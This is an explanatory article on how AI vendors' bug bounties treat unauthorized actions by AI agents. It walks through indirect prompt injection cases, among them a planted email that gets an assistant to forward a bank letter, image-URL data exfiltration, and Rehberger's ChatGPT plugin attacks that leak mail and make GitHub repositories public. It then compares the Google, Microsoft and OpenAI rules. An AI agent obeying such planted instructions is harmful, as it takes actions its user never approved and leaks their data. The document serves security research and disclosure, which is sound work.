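# Unauthorized actions by AI agents as a bug bounty category

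## What is an unauthorized action by an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal set by its user. Agents send email, edit files, buy things and operate household devices using access their users have given them. An unauthorized action is a change to an account, data, money or a device that the agent was technically able to make but that its user neither asked for nor approved. Since 2023, several vendors have begun paying outside researchers who can show how to cause such an action.

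In a bug bounty, a company publishes rules stating which products and kinds of flaw it will pay for, and outside researchers look for such flaws and report them. The company's staff then reproduce each reported flaw, decide whether it qualifies and rate its severity, a process called triage. Google calls its own bounty a Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP), and *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) lists the program's researchers among the checks on Google's agents, alongside automated tests and staff who simulate attacks. A typical bounty report shows a stranger getting past a security check, for instance by reading another customer's messages without the password. Agents fit this pattern badly because a user can lose money or mail even when every security check works as designed.

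### How an agent acts and what it reads

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, developers give it descriptions of the available tools together with the user's request. The model can then respond with a tool call, which is structured text that names one tool and fills in its arguments, such as a recipient and a message body. The surrounding application executes the call and returns the result to the model, which may then call another tool. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) count both reading and writing as tool use in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. Searching a mailbox, for example, is a tool call that changes nothing. Only state-changing actions, such as sending, deleting and paying, can be unauthorized actions in the strict sense.

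Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the model's choice at step $t$ as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here the model $f$ samples its next action $a_t$ based on the user's prompt $p$, the record $Tr_{t-1}$ of earlier actions and their results, and the agent's stored memory $M_t$. A stranger's text usually enters through the record. Once the agent has opened an email, the email's text is part of $Tr$ and influences the next action through the same function as the user's words.

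Developers can mark the email as outside content, which helps somewhat but does not guarantee that the model won't follow instructions in it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that database developers can keep a visitor's input in a slot that the database engine will never execute as a command. A language model has no such slot because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Díaz and colleagues concede that current models do not rigorously separate the parts of a prompt, but advise developers to keep trusted and untrusted text unambiguously apart. In *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected that this advice implies a solution nobody has. An indirect prompt injection is an attack in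 which an outsider plants instructions in content the agent will read and the model follows them.

### The inbox example

Suppose a user has connected an assistant to a mailbox and given it permission to read and to send.

1. The user asks for a summary of the inbox. The application builds a prompt out of its own standing instructions, the descriptions of a read-mail tool and a send-mail tool, and the user's request.
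2. The model calls the read-mail tool. The application runs the call with the credential it received when the user connected the mailbox, and adds the text of twenty messages to the prompt.
3. One message comes from a stranger. Below an ordinary-looking invoice stands a paragraph addressed to the assistant, with instructions to forward the latest letter from the user's bank to an outside address before writing the summary.
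4. The model calls the send-mail tool, with the outside address as recipient and the bank's letter as the body.
5. The application passes the call to the mail server. The server confirms that the credential is genuine, that it has not expired and that it covers sending, and it sends the message. The user gets a summary of the inbox.

No access check failed in this case. The stranger, like anyone else, was allowed to write to the user. The agent was allowed to read the inbox and send from it, and the user may write to any address, including the outside one. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the situation this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

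Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a request to summarize invoices ends in a payment, and explain it by separating authentication from authorization. Authentication establishes who is calling, while authorization determines whether that caller may take a specific action on this person's behalf for this task. The mail server in the example authenticated the caller thoroughly but checked authorization only coarsely, by confirming that the credential covered sending mail in general. Nothing compared the message with the request for a summary. Authorization failed only in the sense that no component was responsible for checking it at that level of detail.

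That omission seems to be common. For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public source code of three toolkits for building agents (LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments) to see what happens between the model's tool call and its execution. All three control which tools the agent has, but by default none applies a fixed rule to the values the model fills in. A payout to an attacker's account therefore passes as long as the account number is in the right format. Developers can add such a rule themselves. The preprint has a single author, who tested no live service, but others can check the finding against the source code.

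The send-mail call in step 4 would look exactly the same if the user had typed, "Forward the bank's latest letter to my accountant," and had given that address. Siu and colleagues base their framework on the idea that whether an action is secure depends on its relation to the context. They define an indirect prompt injection as requiring both an instruction from a source without authority and an action that does not serve the user's task. An instruction inside an email is therefore not an attack in itself. If a user says "do what Priya asks in her last message," Priya's message becomes a legitimate source of instructions. A bounty program therefore needs the user's request as well as the log of tool calls to establish that an action was unauthorized.

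### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a closely related failure a "confused deputy", after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates customers' code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics on its own use in a file in SYSX, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, and one customer named the billing file as the destination. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, which it did, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

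Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler served two masters. It drew some authority from its license and some from the customer who ran it, and it had no way of expressing which of the two it meant to use for a given file. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) turns the story into a formal definition. There is a user $U$, a deputy $D$, and a privilege $(o, r)$, meaning a right $r$ over an object $o$. A confused deputy occurs when

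$$(o,r) \notin Priv(U), \quad (o,r) \in Priv(D),$$

and $U$ sends $D$ a request as a consequence of which $D$ exercises $(o,r)$. The inbox example satisfies this if the stranger takes the part of $U$ and the email counts as the request. The stranger has no right to send mail from the user's account, the agent has that right, and the agent uses it because of what the stranger wrote. The standard catalogue entry, MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, puts the fault in a product that does not sufficiently preserve the original source of a request when passing it on. This fits as well. By the time the call reaches the mail server, it carries no trace of the stranger's email.

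The inbox example differs from Hardy's compiler in several ways. The compiler mixed up two authorities, but the agent has only one, the user's. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes this difference as a shift from asking which principal the deputy was serving to asking what the principal intended. Some agents hold an operator's credentials as well as a user's, so both questions apply to them. The customer at Tymshare also ran the compiler himself and filled in a field meant for customer input, whereas the stranger doesn't run the agent and only leaves text where the agent will find it. Surapani and colleagues add that the agent's decision is probabilistic, so the same email may work once and fail the next time.

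Hardy's proposed remedy was capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The compiler would use the customer's reference for the debugging output and its own for the statistics. An agent given only a reference for reading the inbox could not forward the bank's letter, whatever the email contained. But a user who wants the day's mail answered has to give the agent a way to send email, and the agent could use it to send the reply the stranger wanted. David C argues from this kind of difficulty that the classical confused deputy can be mitigated, while a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" whose risk can only be reduced. That seems right for tools the task needs, but Hardy's remedy still works for tools it does not need.

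### Cross-site request forgery

The web has a similar problem, called cross-site request forgery. Zeller and Felten (2008), in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*, explain it with an imaginary email site. When a user presses "Send Email," the browser requests a web address that contains the recipient, subject and text, and the site sends the message without checking where the request came from. An attacker can put such an address in their own page as the source of an image. When a logged-in user visits that page, the browser tries to load the image and attaches the cookie that identifies the user to the email site, so the site sends the attacker's message in the user's name. Zeller and Felten found flaws of this type at four major sites, including one at the bank ING Direct that let an attacker transfer money out of a customer's account. They explained that the sites authenticated the browser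 and assumed that the user intended its requests. The same explanation applies to the inbox example, with an agent in place of the browser.

Web developers, however, have a workable defense. In *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, Barth, Jackson and Mitchell (2008) describe the most popular one, in which the site puts a hard-to-guess secret in its own forms and refuses any request that arrives without it. They found that many sites implemented it badly, but the principle is sound because the attacker's page cannot supply the secret. The defense fails with an agent because the stranger doesn't need to forge a request. The stranger gives the user's own assistant a reason to send mail, and the assistant would attach any secret the server asked for.

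The agent is also more useful to the attacker than the browser was. A forged web request has to match the site's format exactly. It goes out with the user's cookie, but browsers prevent the attacker's page from reading the reply. Instructions planted for an agent can be in plain English, and the agent reads the results of its own calls, so one paragraph can have it find the bank's letter and then send it.

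Planted instructions are less reliable for an attacker than forged requests, which work every time on an undefended site if the visitor is logged in. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models on planted instructions that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60 percent of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in 19 percent. Rates for individual models ranged from zero to 100 percent. These figures count attempts in a sandbox. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the gap between the two groups, so the range across models is more informative than the averages.

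### What Google means by "rogue actions"

Google calls these events rogue actions, which Díaz and colleagues define as "unintended, harmful, or policy-violating agent behaviors." The definition does not require the agent to revolt. Díaz and colleagues name prompt injection as a key cause, but they also give causes that involve no attacker. For example, a user writes "email Mike about the project update" and the agent picks the wrong Mike, or the agent misreads a button on a complicated website and buys something by accident.

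Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), its public guidance on AI security, uses a similar definition in slightly different words. Google's *Focus on Agents* describes unintended actions, "whether accidental or malicious." Its accidental example is an agent choosing the wrong Mike. Its malicious example is a rule hidden in a calendar invitation that opens the front door when the user later says an unrelated word. Google's *Risks*, the framework's general list, has almost the same definition but limits it to actions "via extensions" (add-on tools). Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* has the plainest test, which is whether an operation is "not aligned with the user's intent."

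These definitions differ slightly if read literally. An agent that obeys its user's order to break a company rule commits a rogue action under the 2025 paper, because it violates a policy, but not under the self-assessment, because it did what the user intended. The self-assessment's definition is the closest to an unauthorized action, though its "operation" could be a lookup as well as a change. Google's reward rules use "rogue action" more narrowly than any of these risk documents.

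Accidental cases can fall outside the formal definition of a confused deputy, which requires a requester who lacks the privilege. When the agent emails the wrong Mike, there is no such requester. It is also debatable whether that email was unauthorized, because the user did ask for an email to a Mike. Approval can be just as unclear when the user gives it by clicking a confirmation prompt, which a product shows before acting.

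### Actions and disclosures

Google lists sensitive data disclosure as a second main risk alongside rogue actions. Díaz and colleagues define it as the unauthorized revelation of private information. Willison wrote in June 2025 that this was the form of prompt injection risk he had seen demonstrated most often. Disclosure can happen without a state-changing action. In one well-known method, planted instructions make the model include an image in its answer, with private data written into the image's web address. When the application tries to display the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server as part of the request, without changing anything in the user's account.

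Email straddles the line. A sent message is a change, made in the user's name and usually impossible to take back, and it can carry private data out. *Focus on Agents* accordingly lists writing an email among the ways an agent can leak information, together with sharing a document and opening a web address. Even the 2025 paper's own illustrations of rogue actions run the two together: its malicious email gets the agent to leak user data, and the message to the wrong Mike shares sensitive information. A way to tell them apart is to imagine the private data removed and ask whether the user would still have a complaint. Applied to four things the stranger's email might bring about in the inbox example, it gives this:

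| Result of the planted instructions | Unauthorized action | Data disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the user's employer a resignation | Yes | No |
| The agent forwards the bank's letter to the stranger | Yes | Yes |
| The summary contains an image whose web address carries the bank's letter | No | Yes |
| The summary contains a false sentence that the stranger wrote | No | No |

In the last row, the injection succeeded because the model did what the stranger wanted, but only the text on the user's screen changed. A user who believes the sentence may act on it, but that action is the user's own.

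## How did bug bounties come to pay for what an agent does?

OpenAI (2023) announced its bug bounty on April 11 and excluded nearly everything a researcher could get a chatbot to say. Under the rules quoted by TechTarget, the content of prompts and responses earned no reward unless it had a "directly verifiable security impact" on a covered service. OpenAI reasoned that model safety issues are not individual, discrete bugs. That made sense for a chatbot that only returned text to the person who prompted it. But developers were already connecting the same models to search engines, mailboxes and code repositories, where text can set off actions that have the kind of impact the exception described.

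### The first demonstrations

Early in 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the person attacking a model was the one typing to it. To test attacks that use instructions planted in content the model reads, they built a mock chat application on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching the web, opening pages, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. The tools returned prepared content and could not reach any real system. In one test, the application read an email containing planted instructions, looked through the user's address book and sent the instructions to the people in it, whose own assistants might then do the same. In another, the model saved part of an injection to its notes and was influenced by it again in a later session, when the user asked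 it to read the notes.

Greshake and colleagues also attacked a real product, Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat. They hid instructions in web pages stored on their own computers, so that no other user would see them, and opened those pages beside Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser. Bing Chat then tried to get the user to reveal their real name, promoted a phishing link by promising a gift card, and gave false summaries of search results. In these attacks Bing Chat only wrote text and ran searches, whereas the mock application also sent email and stored data. Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often the attacks succeeded, though they noted that their prompts often worked on the first attempt. The paper is therefore evidence that such attacks were possible and easy to write, but little evidence of how reliable they were.

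They disclosed the findings to OpenAI and Microsoft but do not report how either company responded. They were unsure whether a new way of delivering a prompt counted as a new vulnerability, because prompts were already known to steer language models. They called this "a grey area."

The security researcher Johann Rehberger soon found the same weakness in a product with real tools. ChatGPT had gained plugins, which let it call outside services. In his 2023 blog post *ChatGPT Plugins*, he showed that a web page read through a plugin could make ChatGPT display an image whose address carried the user's chat history to an attacker, the disclosure method described in the previous section. He had reported the image problem to OpenAI on April 9, two days before the bounty opened. After some discussion, OpenAI told him that displaying images this way was a feature and that it didn't plan to change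 it.

The same post also showed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT call a different plugin, Expedia's flight search, even though the user had not asked about flights. Rehberger suggested calling this "Cross Plugin Request Forgery," after cross-site request forgery. A journalist repeated the experiment for the Tom's Hardware piece *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*, adding a line about flights from Seattle to Hawaii to the end of a copied article. When asked for a summary, ChatGPT summarized the article correctly, then launched Expedia without asking permission and recommended three flights.

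A flight search changes nothing, so Rehberger looked for a more powerful plugin. Zapier's plugin could read a user's mail, among many other things. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, he describes a web page containing instructions for ChatGPT to find the user's latest email, summarize it in 20 words, attach the summary to a web address and open that address. The instructions also stated that ChatGPT did not have to ask for permission. Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called this the first working demonstration he had seen of a ChatGPT plugin attack that took private data. Zapier responded promptly by requiring authenticated confirmation from the user. Rehberger pointed out that without authentication, an attacker could have told ChatGPT to click the confirmation link itself.

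Rehberger's next example altered a user's account, whereas the Zapier attack had only leaked data from a mailbox. He collected the descriptions of 445 approved plugins and found that 51 used OAuth, a standard way for users to let one service act in their account on another. One of these, Chat with Code, worked on GitHub, where developers store and share source code. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger demonstrated a web page that made ChatGPT use this plugin to make all of a user's private repositories public. OpenAI had by then published a rule that it would reject plugins that acted without the user's confirmation, but Chat with Code was in the store anyway. He wrote that he had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times over several months, with little or no result.

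OpenAI removed the plugin soon afterwards, following an incident with no apparent attacker. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* recounts that a Reddit user complained that a conversation with ChatGPT had posted an issue on GitHub, seemingly by accident. The topic reached the front page of the forum Hacker News, and within hours OpenAI took the plugin down because it lacked user confirmation. OpenAI thus treated the problem as one developer's breach of store policy, while Rehberger considered it a weakness of the whole plugin system that OpenAI could have fixed inside ChatGPT. This account of OpenAI's conduct comes only from Rehberger.

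### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft addressed the grey area in August 2023 with *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which defines "command injection" as the ability to insert instructions that make a model deviate from its intended behavior. Adding one's own text to the prompt is not a vulnerability by itself, so text that is merely irrelevant doesn't count. It is a vulnerability if the text makes the model carry out a completely different task, and Microsoft then rates its severity by how the product uses the manipulated response.

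Microsoft treated a response that only the attacker saw as out of scope. It assigned a higher severity when the product showed the response to other users or used it to make decisions that affected them. The same planted sentence could therefore qualify for a bounty in one product but not in another. Attacks on a model's training also had to affect someone other than the attacker. Microsoft asked researchers to send the excluded cases to the product's ordinary feedback channel, like any other bug without security consequences.

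Microsoft (2023) announced a bounty for AI-powered Bing on October 12, presenting the program as a result of the new classification and an earlier research challenge. Help Net Security's *Microsoft announces AI bug bounty program* (2023) reported that, under the matching exclusion, an injection whose output appeared only to the attacker earned no bounty.

The list of what did qualify still concerned conversation, however. According to BetaNews' *Security researchers can pocket financial rewards in the new Microsoft AI Bounty* (2023), it covered:

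- changing Bing's chat behavior for other users
- altering that behavior through configuration settings
- breaking the protections around its memory of past conversations
- revealing its internal prompts and confidential information
- getting around its session limits

Microsoft had accepted that impact on other people is what counts, but its examples came from a product that mainly answered questions, and none was an action in a user's account. Microsoft then widened the bounty in other ways. *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (February 2025) added more Copilot consumer products and introduced rewards for moderate-severity flaws.

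### Google's 2023 criteria

Google published its criteria on October 26, 2023, two weeks after the Bing bounty. The first kind of attack Google (2023) accepted was a prompt injection that is "invisible to victims" and changes the state of the victim's account or any of their assets. The victim must therefore be someone other than the attacker. Google also accepted injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect users, which is close to Microsoft's wording.

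Google rejected reports of offensive, misleading or false output that people produce in their own session, including hallucinations, in which a model makes up facts, and jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model into something its safeguards forbid. The same table also applied the test of a changed account to reports that an attacker had manipulated a model's training or could reliably trigger hidden behavior in it. Google would consider these reports only when the model's output was used to change the state of a victim's account or data.

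Google's criteria do not mention agents, but they can cover them because they describe a result without specifying which product or tool causes it. The wording would have applied to few products at first, since a chatbot that can only write text cannot change anyone's account. It would then apply, without amendment, to any Google model that gained a tool for sending mail or operating a device. Microsoft's list named Bing's chat behavior and session limits, so it could not extend to new tools in the same way. There is no sign that Google chose the words with agents in mind. It said only that it had drawn on the work of its red team, the staff who simulate attacks on its AI systems.

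In the inbox example, the first criterion plainly covers the assistant that sends the employer a resignation. It also covers the forwarded bank letter, if sending a message from the victim's mailbox counts as a change of state. An image that leaks the letter through its web address is harder to classify, because it does not change the account and none of the criteria for prompt attacks mentions the theft of a user's data. A researcher who found such a leak would have had to rely on a catch-all entry for anything that clearly met Google's general standard for a security or abuse issue. Google also did not explain "invisible," so it is unclear whether an attack qualifies if the user sees the planted paragraph but does not recognize it as an instruction, or notices the sent message a minute too late.

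Google put these criteria into its abuse program, which had a different history from its security program. Google had been paying for reports of "product abuse risks" since about 2018, and *Announcing new reward amounts for abuse risk researchers* (Henson and Hupa, 2020) reported that researchers had identified more than 750 of them. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. One example is a technique for flooding a Google Maps listing with fake reviews that Google's systems fail to detect. Google expects to keep the feature behind an abuse risk and put protections around it, whereas a security flaw needs to be fixed.

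Indirect prompt injection fits the description of both an abuse risk and a security vulnerability. Misuse of an assistant's ability to send mail looks like an abuse risk because users want to keep that feature. But the attack also lets a stranger cause changes in someone else's account, and security programs have traditionally paid for reports of that.

### The first year of reports

After a year, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* counted more than 140 reports about its generative AI products. About one in six led a product team to take a protective measure, about the same rate as in Google's other reward programs. Google also noted that many researchers were finding bugs in areas the rules excluded, and that jailbreaks in particular had attracted a lot of research.

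Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who performs it, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all could be impossible. Google also had trouble reproducing reported AI bugs of every kind, because a model can answer the same input differently each time.

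The first of these objections does not apply when a planted email changes another person's account. The other two still partly apply, because an attacker can word a planted instruction in countless ways. But a vendor can treat two emails as one flaw if both reach the same tool by the same route, and it can close that route without anticipating every wording. This is probably the best argument for paying for reports of unauthorized actions but not jailbreaks, although Google did not put it this way.

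Google summarized researchers' main request as "do more." It did not promise to accept jailbreaks into its bounty program, but it planned to give selected researchers grants to study them and help work out how to classify their impact.

### The program of October 2025

On October 6, 2025, Google opened a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced it in *How we're securing the AI frontier* and reported that Google had so far paid over $430,000 for AI-related issues. They said that Google had moved these issues out of its abuse program and into a single set of rules covering both abuse and security rewards.

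Google said it introduced the new program because the old rules were unclear. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes two of Google's security engineering managers, Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, who called the 2023 extension a huge success but acknowledged that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" and that there had been confusion about how Google handled AI-related abuse issues. Researchers no longer have to decide whether a problem counts as abuse or security. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that one panel now reviews every submission and pays the highest reward available under either category.

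Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that a flaw qualifies for the program only if interaction with a language model or other generative system is an integral part of it. The article lists rogue actions first among the qualifying flaws, ahead of the theft of sensitive data. McDade (2025), in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, reports that rogue actions also carry the program's highest base reward. TechRadar defines this top category as attacks that modify a victim's account or data with "a clear security impact." The core of the 2023 criterion had thus become a named category, and data theft, which the 2023 criteria for prompt attacks had left to the catch-all, now had its own entry.

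A definition based on attacks and victims does not obviously cover the email to the wrong Mike, which Google's risk papers count as a rogue action. It does cover physical effects. In an example from heise's *Google*, an attacker uses a manipulated calendar entry to open someone's smart shutters and switch their lights on or off.

Google does not pay for proof that a model followed a planted instruction, but it does pay when the instruction leads to a change in a victim's account. This distinction explains most of the apparent contradiction between news reports of the launch. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both place prompt injection out of scope, together with jailbreaks and alignment issues, while heise lists injections invisible to the victim among the qualifying bugs. The wording in heise closely matches the 2023 criteria and may come from them. Microsoft had also separated the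 injection from its effect in 2023.

Google directs people to report problems with content alone through the feedback button inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that the button records the user's context and the model version, which the safety teams need to diagnose the behavior, and that fixing it requires long-term training across the whole model. The reward panel therefore considers the calendar entry that opens the shutters but leaves a chatbot's false answer to the safety teams.

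## Which programs pay for it now, and how are the rules worded?

In late 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI may each reward a researcher who can hijack one of its own AI agents. All three require more than proof that the model followed a planted instruction. Google also requires a change to the victim's account or data, Microsoft a security impact on someone other than the attacker, and OpenAI a harmful result. A serious attack would usually meet all three requirements, but they give different results in cases such as an action that the user approved without understanding it, or a flaw in an agent that the user built.

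### Google's AI program

Google still runs the AI Vulnerability Reward Program it opened in October 2025. At launch, according to TechRadar, the program defined a rogue action as an attack that modifies a victim's account or data with "a clear security impact."

Google added the condition about security impact later. The criteria from Google (2023) described the required effect only as a change to the victim's account or data. An attack that made an assistant mark a victim's messages as read would have met those criteria, but it would probably fail the current ones because marking a message as read rarely affects anyone's security. Google's reviewers may have rejected such trivial changes before 2025, but the rules did not include this restriction.

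Sending mail doesn't fit the definition neatly. Suppose a planted email gets the assistant in the inbox example to send a resignation to the user's employer. The only change to the account is one more message in the sent folder, and the damage happens at the user's workplace. Google probably counts this anyway, since heise's example of a qualifying attack was a calendar entry that opens someone's smart shutters, which doesn't damage any data either.

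Google's maximum reward depends on the product as well as the action. SecurityWeek reported that Google sorts its products into flagship, standard and other tiers, and that the maximum for the same attack is lower on a standard product than on a flagship one.

### Chrome's browsing agent

Chrome has its own reward program, with more specific wording for agents. On December 8, 2025, Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, announced that Google had updated the program's guidelines to cover the browser's new agent. Google would pay for serious vulnerabilities that "demonstrate breaches in the security boundaries." According to The Hacker News' *Google adds layered defenses to Chrome* (2025), these include indirect prompt injections that allow an attacker to do any of the following:

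- carry out rogue actions without confirmation
- extract sensitive data "without an effective opportunity for user approval"
- bypass a mitigation that should have stopped the attack

The AI program's definition of a rogue action does not mention confirmation, but Chrome's wording specifies that the action happens "without confirmation." If an attacker plants a purchase and the agent pauses for the user to approve it, the purchase does not fit Chrome's wording, though the researcher might still argue that the attack bypassed some other mitigation.

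How much this covers depends on when the agent is supposed to ask. Parker says the agent needs the user's confirmation before it opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banking and medical sites, and before Chrome signs in to a site with a saved password. The agent "will try to pause" before purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions, and either get permission or ask the user to do the last step. The wording is "try" because models make some of these judgments, and Parker says Google is still working on their accuracy.

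Many smaller actions need no confirmation. In Parker's example, the agent puts T-shirts in a shopping cart on its own and stops only at the payment page. If a planted product review made the agent add another shirt, it would have acted without confirmation and against the user's wishes. But the user could remove the shirt before paying, and Google's references to serious vulnerabilities and security boundaries suggest Google would not pay for this alone.

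The wording about data may be more generous to researchers than the wording about actions. A dialog that asks for approval but hides where the data will go is still a confirmation, but it arguably gives the user no "effective opportunity" to decide. It is unclear whether Google intended this difference, which could easily be an accident of drafting.

The item about mitigations is the broadest, because Chrome has several of them. They include a second model that vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal, limits on which sites the agent may act on during a task, and a classifier that checks every page for planted instructions. Read strictly, though, the item covers only a bypass that lets an attack succeed, so a researcher who fools the classifier but is stopped by the second model might get nothing. In 2023, Google had a narrower version of this rule, which accepted cases where an adversary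 could reliably trigger a misclassification in a security control.

### Microsoft's Copilot programs

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on April 7, 2026, covers the consumer version of Copilot on the web, in Edge, in mobile apps, in Windows, and on WhatsApp and Telegram. In October 2025, Microsoft added a reference to Copilot Mode, which is built into Edge. The bounty page has no separate category for unauthorized actions. To qualify, a vulnerability must have "a direct and demonstrable impact on the security of our customers."

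Microsoft removed its 2023 list of in-scope vulnerabilities in November 2024 and now refers researchers to its severity classification for AI systems. Researchers therefore have to work out from general categories whether an action by Copilot qualifies.

Microsoft's award table sorts flaws by technical type, and the closest match for a planted instruction is "Inference Manipulation," which Microsoft (2023) defined as manipulating a model's response to individual requests without modifying the model itself. A planted instruction might also qualify as command injection, Microsoft's 2023 term for inserted instructions that divert a model. But the table lists command injection in the same row as SQL injection, an attack on databases, so Microsoft may mean the traditional kind, in which an attacker gets a computer to run operating-system commands. The classification could affect a researcher's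 award, because the top award in that row is two and a half times the top award for inference manipulation, and Microsoft pays the highest award for which a submission qualifies.

Most of the wording relevant to agents is in the exclusions. Microsoft does not normally pay for prompt injections that "do not have a security impact on users other than the attacker." This doesn't exclude the inbox example, because the attacker wrote the email and someone else lost the bank letter. Microsoft also excludes flaws "requiring extensive or unlikely user actions." Asking for an inbox summary is ordinary, but an attack that works only when the victim asks for a certain file in certain words could be excluded.

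A broader exclusion covers "vulnerability patterns or categories" for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations." Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, so a vendor could truthfully say it was investigating mitigations for years and exclude every attack that uses planted instructions. Microsoft presumably doesn't apply the exclusion that widely, since its award table still includes inference manipulation. But researchers can't tell beforehand which attacks the exclusion covers, and Microsoft reserves the right to reject submissions at its sole discretion.

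Microsoft also tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. A planted instruction works because the model follows it, so it could be considered a flaw in the model. But OpenAI's agent rules cover OpenAI's own products, and Copilot belongs to Microsoft. If each company attributed the problem to the other, neither would pay. Microsoft can avoid this by treating anything harmful Copilot does with the model's output as a Copilot vulnerability, which seems the more sensible reading.

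Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for work and school accounts, had a separate bounty with different exclusions. Microsoft ran it only from February 17 to March 18, 2026, and only for participants in a hacking event called Zero Day Quest. The scope included Outlook, Teams and Word, so it covered the mailboxes and documents an office agent works on. Since the program closed, researchers have had to seek bounties for Microsoft 365 Copilot findings through other routes, such as Microsoft's Standard Award Policy, which can cover submissions outside individual programs.

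In that program, Microsoft refused to pay for vulnerabilities in "a user-created agent that has an insecure design or implementation." Suppose an employee builds an agent with a mail-sending tool and no approval step, and a planted email then makes the agent send something. Microsoft could attribute the flaw to the employee. OpenAI took a similar view in 2023, when it treated Chat with Code as one developer's breach of store policy. The exclusion is reasonable if the builder switched off a safeguard, but harder to defend if the platform never supplied one. Mellafe Zuvic found that safeguards were missing from the default settings of three other toolkits. Microsoft's consumer program has no exclusion specific to agents, but its exclusion of flaws in "user-created content or applications" could have the same effect.

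The event's rules also excluded flaws that Microsoft could address by updating only its documentation. This matters for agents because vendors often tell users to check what an agent is about to do. If Microsoft had judged such a warning sufficient, it would have owed nothing for the report.

### OpenAI's three clauses on agents

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty on March 25 for issues that pose a risk "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability." Under the heading of agentic risks, OpenAI accepts reports that:

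- an attacker's text can "reliably hijack a victim's agent" and trick it into a harmful action or into leaking the user's sensitive information
- an OpenAI agent "performs a disallowed action on OpenAI's website at scale"
- an OpenAI agent performs "some potentially harmful action not listed above," provided the report shows "plausible and material harm"

OpenAI's hijacking clause is the closest to Google's rogue actions category, but it requires the attack to work at least 50 percent of the time. It covers both actions and leaks, so a researcher doesn't have to decide whether forwarding the bank's letter is mainly an action or a leak. Unlike Google's rule, it doesn't require the attack to modify an account or data. The resignation email plainly qualifies as a harmful action, wherever the harm occurs.

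OpenAI's clause about its own website protects the company more than its users. It might cover an agent that opened accounts in bulk, for example. The user may well have asked for this, and then it would not be an unauthorized action in the sense used here, even though OpenAI forbids it.

The clause on other harmful actions does not mention an attacker, so on its own it could cover an agent that causes damage by mistake. But the program's general rules require that an issue "can be abused by an attacker" to cause material harm, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. OpenAI has not explained how the clause and the general rule fit together, so it is unclear whether an agent's own errors qualify.

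Another general rule limits all three clauses. ITPro reports that OpenAI must be able to address a flaw through a clear set of steps, and that it does not reward "requests for general product improvements." A report that ChatGPT sometimes obeys planted text would probably be rejected, because the only remedy is a better model. OpenAI is more likely to accept a report that planted text can make ChatGPT use a particular tool without approval, because it can change how that tool works. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the public program, though it periodically runs private campaigns on certain harms, such as biological risks.

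OpenAI's program covers the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex, the browsing agent Operator and ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to outside services, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI also accepts reports of flaws in integrations that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, if someone could abuse them to cause material harm. This differs considerably from how Rehberger says OpenAI handled his plugin reports in 2023.

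OpenAI requires researchers who test such integrations to follow the terms of service of any third party involved. An attack like Rehberger's on GitHub repositories passes through a service that OpenAI doesn't control, so OpenAI's permission to test its own agent would not be enough if that service's terms forbade the test.

### The rules compared

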